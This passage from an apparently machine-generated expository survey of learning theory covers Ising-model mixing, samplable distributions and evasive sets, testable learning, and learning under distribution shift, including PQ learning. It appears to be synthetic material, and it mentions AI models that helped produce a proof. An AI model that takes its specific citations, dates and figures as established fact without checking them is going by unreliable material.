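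Putting this circuit in front of the target f gives a constant-depth circuit whose inputs are the independent bits of u. The earlier theorems then give a low-degree polynomial g(u) that is close to f(x) on average. The learner is given x, not u, so the proof also needs the inverse sampler. If two neighbours in the chain differ, the later one must have been fresh. If they agree, it was fresh with probability 1/9, so the inverse sampler treats it as fresh with that probability. Each part of u therefore depends on at most two bits of x, and substituting these parts into g gives a polynomial in x of at most twice the degree. This polynomial is as close to the target as g is, because drawing u and computing x gives the same distribution of pairs (u, x) as drawing x and applying the inverse sampler.

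The choice of sampler matters. If u recorded whether each bit differs from the previous one, x_i would depend on the parity of all the earlier changes, which small constant-depth circuits cannot compute. In a general graph, mixing lets the sampler ignore distant bits, and polynomial growth ensures that few bits are nearby. Furst, Jackson and Smith had already used the same idea in 1991 for independent biased bits, generating each one from a group of fair bits with a small circuit.

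The two maps appear only in the proof. The learner runs polynomial regression at a high enough degree, so it does not need the graph or the interaction strengths. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also prove that halfspaces can be learned agnostically under Ising models with weak interactions, in time n^O(log²(1/ε)/ε²). That running time is close to the bound for uniform inputs.

### Does mixing hold?

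Strong spatial mixing generally requires weak interactions, and how weak depends on the graph. Let β be the factor that multiplies an input's probability when two neighbours agree instead of disagreeing. On a chain, correlations fade for every β, and the chain above has β = 9. On graphs where every node has at most four neighbours, mixing holds for β between 0.5 and 2. For a square grid without external fields, Lars Onsager's exact solution from the 1940s shows that distant bits remain correlated once β exceeds 1 + √2 (about 2.41). At that threshold, neighbours agree about 85% of the time. Images with large light and dark regions look more like samples from a grid with β above the threshold than below it.

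Polynomial growth is also restrictive, because random graphs and many networks grow exponentially. *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes this condition for graphs with a bounded number of neighbours per node. Its sampler repeatedly redraws one bit at a time, given the bit's neighbours. To find a bit's final value, it traces back only the earlier random choices that affected it, typically about log n of them, even if millions of nodes are nearby. However, the interactions must be weaker. If each node has at most four neighbours, β must lie between about 0.88 and 1.14, so an isolated pair of bits would agree at most 53% of the time.

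A later version of the paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, retitled *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes*, does not use samplers. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the researchers asked it for a learning algorithm under the Dobrushin condition, which their first method did not cover. This condition limits the combined influence of all other bits on any one bit. The model produced a proof based on stochastic localization, which the researchers developed into a simpler theory with further help from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

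The new proof hides the bits of an input one by one at random times, so that each is still visible at time s with probability e^(−s). It measures how well the visible bits predict a function g. If g is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below r, seeing fewer than r bits does not change its average value. Predicting a parity of ten independent fair bits, for example, requires all ten to be visible, which has probability e^(−10s). Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the predictable part of any such g also decays exponentially in s under Ising models with weak interactions, at a rate proportional to r. A function that stays predictable while some bits are hidden must therefore be close to a low-degree polynomial. This gives a notion of high degree that does not require a Fourier basis.

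Random perturbation also helps when the bits are correlated. The algorithm in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* learns juntas on O(log n) bits in polynomial time under graphical models whose external fields have been randomly perturbed. It first learns the graph from unlabelled inputs and then searches greedily for the relevant bits. Kalai and Teng's smoothed model is the case where the graph has no edges.

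None of the mixing results covers a cause that affects every bit. The length of an email changes the probability of nearly every word, so the correlation between two words does not fade with distance in any sparse graph. The copies of x₁ also fail the mixing conditions, but lifting handles them at depth 1. The chain is the opposite case, since it mixes rapidly but has a tree depth of 50.

### Distributions that an efficient process can produce

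Both approaches need some idea of how the bits are related. In 1993, Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proposed a model with a much weaker assumption, that some efficient process produces the inputs. A distribution is samplable if a polynomial-size circuit, called its generator, turns uniformly random bits into inputs with that distribution. The learner must succeed under every samplable distribution without receiving the generator, but it may use more examples and time if the generator is larger.

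The argument for this model is that the adversary in standard PAC learning has unlimited computing power while the learner does not. If no small circuit can sample from D, producing even one example takes more than polynomial time, so the learning process is already inefficient. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) add that every distribution that arises in practice is samplable if efficient computation can simulate any physical process, as many computer scientists believe. The assumption still excludes most mathematically possible distributions. There are nearly 2^(2^n) ways to choose half of all n-bit strings, far more than there are polynomial-size circuits, so almost none of the random halves described above is samplable.

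However, the distributions in the main hardness proofs are samplable. A small circuit can store the list of examples for a graph-colouring problem and pick one at random. An eavesdropper can efficiently produce the encrypted messages used in the cryptographic reductions. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) accordingly describes learning arbitrary polynomial-size circuits under all samplable distributions as intractable under cryptographic conjectures.

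Considering only distributions that a polynomial-size circuit can sample from rarely reduces the number of examples needed. If a class has polynomial VC dimension, such a circuit can store a largest shattered set and sample from the adversary's distribution on it, so the usual lower bound still applies. The restriction can help only if the class has a shattered set of superpolynomial size that no polynomial-size circuit can sample from.

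### Evasive sets and memorised labels

Blanc and colleagues built such a class in 2025. They looked for a large set H of n-bit strings to which every samplable distribution gives little probability. Some exceptions are unavoidable, because a circuit can store a string from H and output it every time, and a circuit with s gates can store about s/n strings. They therefore call H evasive if, for every distribution with a generator of size s, all but the k most likely strings in H have total probability below ε, where k may be polynomial in s and 1/ε.

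Most random sets of the right density are evasive. Put each n-bit string into H independently with a small probability δ, where δ is at most ε/2, and consider any one distribution D. At most k strings have probability 1/k or more. The other strings are individually so unlikely that their total probability inside H is almost certainly close to δ or less. The chance that it reaches ε is at most

e^(−εk/6).

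There are s^O(n+s) circuits of size s, so if s ≥ n and k is of order (s log s)/ε, the chances for all the circuits add up to less than 1. Some set H therefore evades all of them. With δ about 2^(−n/2), such a set has at least 2^(n/2) strings, or about 10^15 for n = 100.

Let the class contain every function that is 0 outside H, with any labels at all inside it. It shatters H, so its VC dimension is the size of H, and a learner that must succeed under every distribution needs 2^Ω(n) examples even for an error of 0.1. Under samplable distributions, a learner only needs to memorise the labels it has seen and answer 0 everywhere else. It can err only on unseen strings in H. The strings outside the k most likely ones contribute less than ε to the error. A string with probability p is missing from m examples with probability (1 − p)^m, so it contributes p(1 − p)^m on average, which is at most 1/(em),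 where e is about 2.718. The expected error is therefore at most

ε + k/(em).

If k is 10,000 and ε is 0.01, a million examples bring this below 0.014. In general, on the order of k/ε examples are enough, and this number is polynomial in the size of the generator. The learner doesn't need to recognise H or know which strings are most likely.

This separation between the two models needs no unproved assumption, but most functions in the class are too complicated for any small circuit to compute. For classes of polynomial-size circuits, polynomially many examples are always enough, so a separation has to concern computing time. Blanc and colleagues prove such a separation by giving the inputs in H pseudorandom labels instead of arbitrary ones. The same memorising learner works under samplable distributions. But if any distribution is allowed, the inputs can be drawn from H, and an efficient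 learner that predicted their labels would break the pseudorandom functions.

These targets have small circuits only if a small circuit can decide whether a string belongs to H. The random construction does not provide such a circuit, so Blanc and colleagues conjecture that explicit evasive sets exist, which are large evasive sets whose members are easy to recognise but hard to sample. A proof would imply P ≠ NP, but they prove the conjecture in a model where all circuits can consult the same random function.

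| Class | Learnable in polynomial time under | Hard under | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every function that is 0 outside an evasive set H | Samplable distributions | Some distribution; needs exponentially many examples | None |
| Pseudorandom functions on an explicit evasive set, 0 elsewhere | Samplable distributions | Some distribution; needs more than polynomial time | One-way functions exist, and so do explicit evasive sets |
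| Every function that is 0 outside a set H that evades generators of size s but not larger ones | Distributions with generators of size s | A distribution with a generator of size about sn log s; needs exponentially many examples | None |

The last row shows that samplability alone may be too vague an assumption. For 100-bit inputs and s = 10,000, a generator roughly 1,300 times larger, up to a constant factor, is enough to make learning infeasible. Both generators are small by the usual polynomial standard, so anyone relying on such a guarantee needs a bound on the data source's complexity.

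All three classes are artificial. In the first, H comes from a proof that such sets exist, and nobody has written one down. The second uses labels designed to be unpredictable, and the learner succeeds only because it hardly ever meets a string in H that it has not memorised. Blanc and colleagues argue that their result with a random function suggests that the effect is general, but it still concerns functions built around an evasive set. For DNF formulas and intersections of halfspaces, the distributions behind the known hardness results are samplable, so those results still apply when we assume samplability. Blanc and colleagues treat samplability as a minimum requirement for realistic distributions, and leave open which property of a class determines how many examples it needs under that requirement.

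## What does a guarantee for one distribution say about test data from another?

All the guarantees so far, including those for samplable distributions, assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. They can fail under distribution shift, when the test inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. A theorem may also assume the wrong distribution, as when a learner designed for uniform inputs receives correlated ones. A distribution-free guarantee avoids this second problem because it holds for every input distribution, but it doesn't protect against distribution shift.

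The elimination algorithm for conjunctions succeeds under every distribution, but only if the training and test data come from the same one. If the target is the AND of ten bits, the algorithm usually outputs the always-0 hypothesis after 140 uniform examples. That hypothesis has an error of 0.35 on test data in which each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.9. Lifting and the other methods for families of distributions also need training and test data from the same distribution.

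### How much can the error grow?

Let D be the training distribution and D′ the test distribution, and suppose that no input is more than K times as likely under D′ as under D. If W is the set of inputs on which the hypothesis h and the target f disagree, then

error_D′(h, f) = Σ_{x∈W} D′(x) ≤ Σ_{x∈W} K D(x) = K × error_D(h, f).

The error therefore grows by at most a factor of K, for any learner and concept class. A learner that reaches error ε/K on the training distribution has error at most ε on the test distribution.

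Suppose the training bits are uniform and each test bit is 1 with probability 0.6. The string of all 1s has the largest increase in probability, by a factor of K. With ten bits, K is (0.6/0.5)^10, or about 6.2, so a hypothesis with 1% error under the uniform distribution has at most 6.2% error under the test distribution. With 100 bits, K is 1.2^100, or about 83 million, and the bound gives no information about a hypothesis with 1% error. For conjunctions over 100 bits, the counting bound would require about 93 billion uniform examples to guarantee a test error of at most 0.1 this way with 95% confidence.

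The bound is this weak partly because it depends on a single string that both distributions almost never produce. About 98.5% of the test inputs have at most 70 ones, and each of these is at most 432 times as likely under the test distribution as under the uniform distribution. A hypothesis with error ε under the uniform distribution therefore has a test error of at most 432ε + 0.015, and about 570,000 examples are enough to bring this bound below 0.1. But the error can still increase greatly, from 2.8% under the uniform distribution to 54% on the test inputs for a hypothesis that is wrong exactly on the inputs with at least 60 ones.

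Bartlett and Williamson (1991), in *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model*, considered it too stringent to demand success under every distribution. They required distributions to meet a "reasonableness" criterion with an adjustable parameter, an early use of limits on how far a distribution may depart from a convenient one. This let them extend results for the uniform distribution to non-uniform ones, including a bound on the time that the perceptron algorithm, which adjusts its weights after each mistake, takes to learn a halfspace. They also thought it unrealistic to assume identical training and test distributions, and gave bounds on the number of examples needed when the two differ.

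### Learners that test their assumption

In the agnostic setting, a test on fresh labelled examples cannot always reveal that a learner's assumption about the distribution is wrong. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, describe a learner whose error should be within 0.01 of the best concept's but turns out to be 0.25. The best concept may have an error of 0.24, in which case the learner has met its guarantee. But the learner could have the same error if some concept is almost perfect and the learner missed it because the inputs do not follow the assumed distribution.

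Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced testable learning, in which the learner may reject its data. If it accepts, its hypothesis must have error at most OPT + ε with high probability, whatever the distribution of the inputs. It must also accept with high probability when the inputs follow the assumed distribution D, which prevents it from rejecting everything.

Checking directly that the inputs are uniform would take on the order of 2^(n/2) examples. For Gaussian inputs, no finite number of examples is enough, because the data might come from a huge but finite list of points drawn from a Gaussian. But a testable learner only has to reject the distributions on which it would fail. It can do this by checking moments, which are the averages of products of a few coordinates. When the bits are 1 and −1, these products are parities, and under the uniform distribution every parity of one or more bits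 averages 0. The learner estimates the averages of all parities of up to k bits, rejects if any is too far from 0, and otherwise runs L1 polynomial regression.

Biased bits fail this test at k = 1. An input with added copies of x₁ fails at k = 2, because the product of x₁ and a copy is always 1. The uniform distribution over strings with an even number of 1s passes for every k below n, although it leaves out half of all strings. The learner may accept this distribution as long as regression also works on it.

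### What matching moments certify

Regression succeeds under the actual distribution D′ if some low-degree polynomial is close to the target f on average under D′. A polynomial p that is close to f under the uniform distribution may not be close under D′, even if the two distributions have the same low-degree moments. The gap |p(x) − f(x)| is not a low-degree polynomial, so these moments do not determine its average.

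Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, solved this problem with sandwiching polynomials. These are two low-degree polynomials with

p₁(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p₂(x)

at every input, whose gap p₂ − p₁ averages at most ε under D. The gap is a low-degree polynomial, so its average is nearly the same under every distribution that passes the test, provided the coefficients are not too large. Since f always lies between the two polynomials, both are close to f under D′ as well.

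For example, let f be the AND of ten bits out of 100, with values 0 and 1. Take p₁ = 0 and p₂ to be the AND of four of the ten bits, which has degree 4 and averages 1/16 under the uniform distribution. About 1.5 million examples are enough to check, with 95% confidence, that all 4.1 million parities of one to four bits have averages within 0.01 of zero. Written as a sum of parities, p₂ has a constant term of 1/16 and 15 other coefficients of size 1/16, so it averages at most 0.072 under any distribution that passes the check. Since f ≤ p₂, f is 1 on at most 7.2% of the inputs. A test for full uniformity would need on the order of 10^15 examples.

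For agnostically learning halfspaces under Gaussian or uniform inputs, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan obtained a running time of n^Õ(1/ε⁴). Gollakota and colleagues reduced this to n^Õ(1/ε²), which matches the best known time for learning without a test, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Their method also works for constant-depth circuits and functions of a constant number of halfspaces, with little or no increase in running time. The tester requires the low-degree moments of the distribution it checks for.

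### When testing is expensive

Monotone functions can be learned agnostically under the uniform distribution in time 2^Õ(√n/ε²), but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that testable learning takes time 2^Ω(n). To see why, let D′ be uniform over a list of 100,000 random strings of 100 bits. Almost certainly, no string on the list has a 1 in every position where another string does, so every labeling of the list matches some monotone function. Suppose an adversary chooses the labels by coin tosses. A sample of 100 examples has about a 95% chance of containing no repeated string, and it then looks just like uniform inputs with random labels, which the learner must accept. But some monotone function fits the whole list perfectly, while the learner can only guess the labels of the strings it hasn't seen, which are nearly all of them. The full proof uses an exponentially long list. A similar argument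 applies to convex sets under Gaussian inputs.

A class allows such a trick when it can fit random labels on typical inputs from D. Its Rademacher complexity measures how well it can do this on m inputs. Gollakota and colleagues proved that this complexity determines how many examples testable learning needs, and they conclude that testable learning is possible exactly when uniform convergence holds under D. One example is enough to learn Kulkarni's class (the whole interval and all its finite subsets) under the uniform distribution, but no finite number is enough to learn it testably, because the inputs might come from a long finite list of points.

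Researchers have since applied the idea more widely. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies learners that also test the assumption that the probability of a wrong label stays below a fixed limit. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) applies the approach to algorithms that decide whether an unknown function is close to a halfspace. Its algorithms check their own assumptions and are still much more efficient than distribution-free testing.

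### Using unlabelled test inputs

Testable learning still assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) drops this assumption. The learner receives labelled examples from a known type of distribution D, such as the uniform distribution, and unlabelled inputs from an arbitrary test distribution D′. If the learner accepts, its hypothesis must have low error under D′, and it must accept with high probability if D′ equals D.

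Even when some concept fits every label, the user cannot directly check the hypothesis's predictions on the test inputs, because those inputs have no labels. In the example with ten bits, the always-0 hypothesis makes almost no mistakes on uniform examples, and those examples don't show that it will fail elsewhere. But a moment test on the unlabelled test inputs shows that each bit is 1 about 90% of the time.

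The general algorithm first compares the moments of the test inputs with those of D. If they match, it fits a polynomial p of degree k to the training labels by least squares and predicts with its sign. The polynomial p need not be one of the sandwiching polynomials, so the analysis uses squared gaps. At every input,

(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p₁)² + 2(p₂ − p₁)².

Both terms on the right are polynomials of degree at most 2k. If the training and test moments match up to that degree, each polynomial has nearly the same average on both sets of inputs, so a good fit on the training data implies a good fit on the test data. This argument requires the squared gap between the sandwiching polynomials to be small on average. For decision trees with s leaves and uniform training inputs, the running time is n^O(log(s/ε)), about the same as for the low-degree algorithm without distribution shift.

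A faster method works for halfspaces when some halfspace fits all the labels. Suppose the inputs are points in the plane, the boundary passes through the origin, and the training data determine its direction to within one degree. The label is then uncertain only in two opposite wedges of two degrees each, and the learner accepts if few test inputs fall in them. This method can fail if the boundary is so far from the origin that nearly all training labels are the same, because its direction is then hard to determine. In that case, the learner can use low-degree moments of the test inputs to certify that few of them lie far from the origin in any direction, so predicting the majority training label is safe. The combined method runs in time n^O(log(1/ε)) for Gaussian training inputs.

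The learner can use linear algebra to learn parities from correctly labeled examples, whatever the training distribution. If 110 and 011 both have label 1, their sum modulo 2, 101, must have label 0. The learner accepts the test data if nearly all test inputs are sums of training inputs. Among 10,000 examples of 100 bits, at most 100 can fail to be sums of earlier ones, so a further input from the same distribution fails to be a sum of them with probability at most 1%. But for monotone functions, learning with distribution shift takes time 2^Ω(n) even with correct labels.

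No test of unlabelled inputs can detect a change in the labelling rule. If the rule is reversed for the test data, the inputs look the same, but the hypothesis is almost always wrong. Guarantees for imperfect labels therefore depend on λ, the smallest possible sum of a single concept's training and test errors. Klivans and colleagues guarantee an error of O(λ) + ε and prove that a dependence of this order is unavoidable. Users cannot measure λ without test labels.

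### Rejecting single inputs

A learner with these guarantees may reject a whole test set because of a small or harmless shift. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the learner instead abstains on individual inputs. It must make few mistakes on the test inputs it accepts, and it may reject at most a fraction η of inputs from the training distribution.

In the example with 100 bits, the learner could abstain on every input with at least 60 ones. It would then abstain on only 2.8% of uniform inputs. Each remaining input would be at most five times as likely in the test as in training, so the learner's error could grow at most fivefold. But it would abstain on 54% of the test inputs, which the definition permits.

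Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the fastest known algorithms of this kind for several classes. They first learn a hypothesis by L1 regression and then choose which inputs to reject:

1. Separate the inputs by the label that the hypothesis gives them. For each label, look for a low-degree polynomial whose average contribution from the accepted test inputs is much more than R times as large as in training.
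2. If there is one, find a threshold for its size above which the test inputs have at least R times as much probability as the training inputs. Reject everything above the threshold and return to step 1.
3. If there is none, stop.

Each round removes at least R times as much probability from the test distribution as from the training distribution. Since the test distribution has probability 1 in total, the rounds together reject at most about 1/R of the training inputs, or about η when R = 1/η. The accepted inputs then satisfy a weaker version of the condition in the K-fold bound, one that limits low-degree polynomials instead of every input. With sandwiching polynomials, this weaker condition is enough to show that the error grows at most about R-fold.

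Requiring the training and test distributions to have exactly the same moments would be too strict. If the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, their moments differ, but no test input is more than twice as likely as it was in training.

The method needs only a small average gap between the sandwiching polynomials, whereas earlier methods needed a small average squared gap. For some classes, this greatly reduces the degree of the polynomials. The table gives running times for constant error and rejection rates when one concept fits all labels.

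| Class | Training distribution | Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Best earlier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform | n^O(log² s) | n^Õ(√s) |
| Circuits of size s with t layers | Uniform | n^((log s)^O(t)) | n^(√s (log s)^O(t)), for formulas only |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 | Uniform | Polynomial | 2^O(n) |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Log-concave, with average 0 and variance 1 in every direction | Polynomial | None |

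DNF formulas now take quasi-polynomial time, as they do in ordinary learning from uniform random examples. All these results depend on the training distribution. If that distribution can be arbitrary, PQ learning of conjunctions is as hard as ordinary PAC learning of DNF formulas.

With imperfect labels, rejecting fewer inputs increases the error bound. Suppose the concept with the smallest combined error has training error λ_train. If λ_train is 1% and the learner may reject 10% of training inputs, the bound includes a term of up to 20%. Some of this tradeoff is unavoidable, because in simple examples either the error or the rejection rate must be of order √λ_train.

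### A sharper guarantee for imperfect labels

For learners that accept or reject the whole test set, the standard agnostic guarantee was an error of λ + OPT + ε, where OPT is the best concept's training error. If nothing has shifted, λ equals 2 OPT, so the guarantee allows three times the best possible error. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removed the OPT term. The new requirement is that, for every concept f in the class,

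Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] on test inputs ≤ (training error of f) + ε.

This does not involve the test labels. Let f be the concept that attains λ. If h misclassifies a test example, either f misclassifies it too or h disagrees with f. The test error of h is therefore at most the sum of f's test and training errors plus ε, which is λ + ε. If the best concept errs on 5% of examples and the training and test data have the same distribution, the bound falls from 15% to 10%, ignoring ε.

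A learner can make h satisfy the requirement on the training distribution by repeatedly calling an agnostic learner, then use a moment test to check that h also satisfies it on the test inputs. The test compares the averages of low-degree products multiplied by h(x). All known upper bounds on running time still apply.

The stricter requirement also allows stronger lower bounds. When there is no shift, a learner that meets it can be turned into an ordinary agnostic learner with excess error of order √ε. Stavropoulos uses this to show that, for halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, statistical query algorithms need time n^Ω(1/ε). The best known algorithm takes n^Õ(1/ε²). The earlier lower bound, for the weaker guarantee, had only log(1/ε) in the exponent. As in testable learning, the number of examples depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class.

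### Can different training data be better?

The distribution shifts discussed so far only make learning harder, but *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, December 2025) proves that, if one-way functions exist, an efficient learner can sometimes do better by training on a distribution other than the test distribution.

The construction starts with a pseudorandom family in which an n-bit key determines each function. It then changes the labels of n special inputs so that the label of the i-th special input is the i-th bit of the key. The test distribution is uniform. If the training inputs are all special, the learner can read off the key and compute every label. With n = 100, the learner needs about 760 examples to recover the whole key with 95% confidence.

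If the training inputs are uniform too, the special ones have a total probability of 100/2^100, so the learner will almost certainly never see one. The other labels are pseudorandom. Pérez-Guijarro proves that for large n, no efficient learner can predict much more than 75% of them correctly, on average over the keys. A learner with unlimited time could try every key instead, so the special training inputs help by reducing the computation needed.

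The K-fold bound gives no information here, because nearly all test inputs have probability zero in training. Learning succeeds anyway because the special examples identify the target exactly, and an exact hypothesis is correct under every distribution. These examples work like membership queries chosen in advance.

Juntas may be a less artificial example, since a learner that finds the exact function from biased training inputs makes no errors on uniform inputs either. But nobody has proved that juntas can't be learned efficiently from uniform examples.

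The effect depends on some examples being far more informative than others. Pérez-Guijarro calls a class regular if the number of distinct inputs in a training set reliably measures how informative the set is about the target. More precisely, if one training distribution very probably yields at least as many distinct inputs as another, then some algorithm using examples from the first must do at least as well, for every target and every test distribution. The class with the hidden key is not regular, because 100 special inputs are more informative to an efficient learner than millions of others.

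If some training distribution makes a regular class efficiently learnable for a uniform test distribution, uniform training examples do too. Uniform samples rarely contain repeats, so a polynomially larger uniform sample very probably has at least as many distinct inputs as a sample from any other distribution. The theorem does not cover other test distributions, which may make some inputs so common that a sample consists mostly of repeats.
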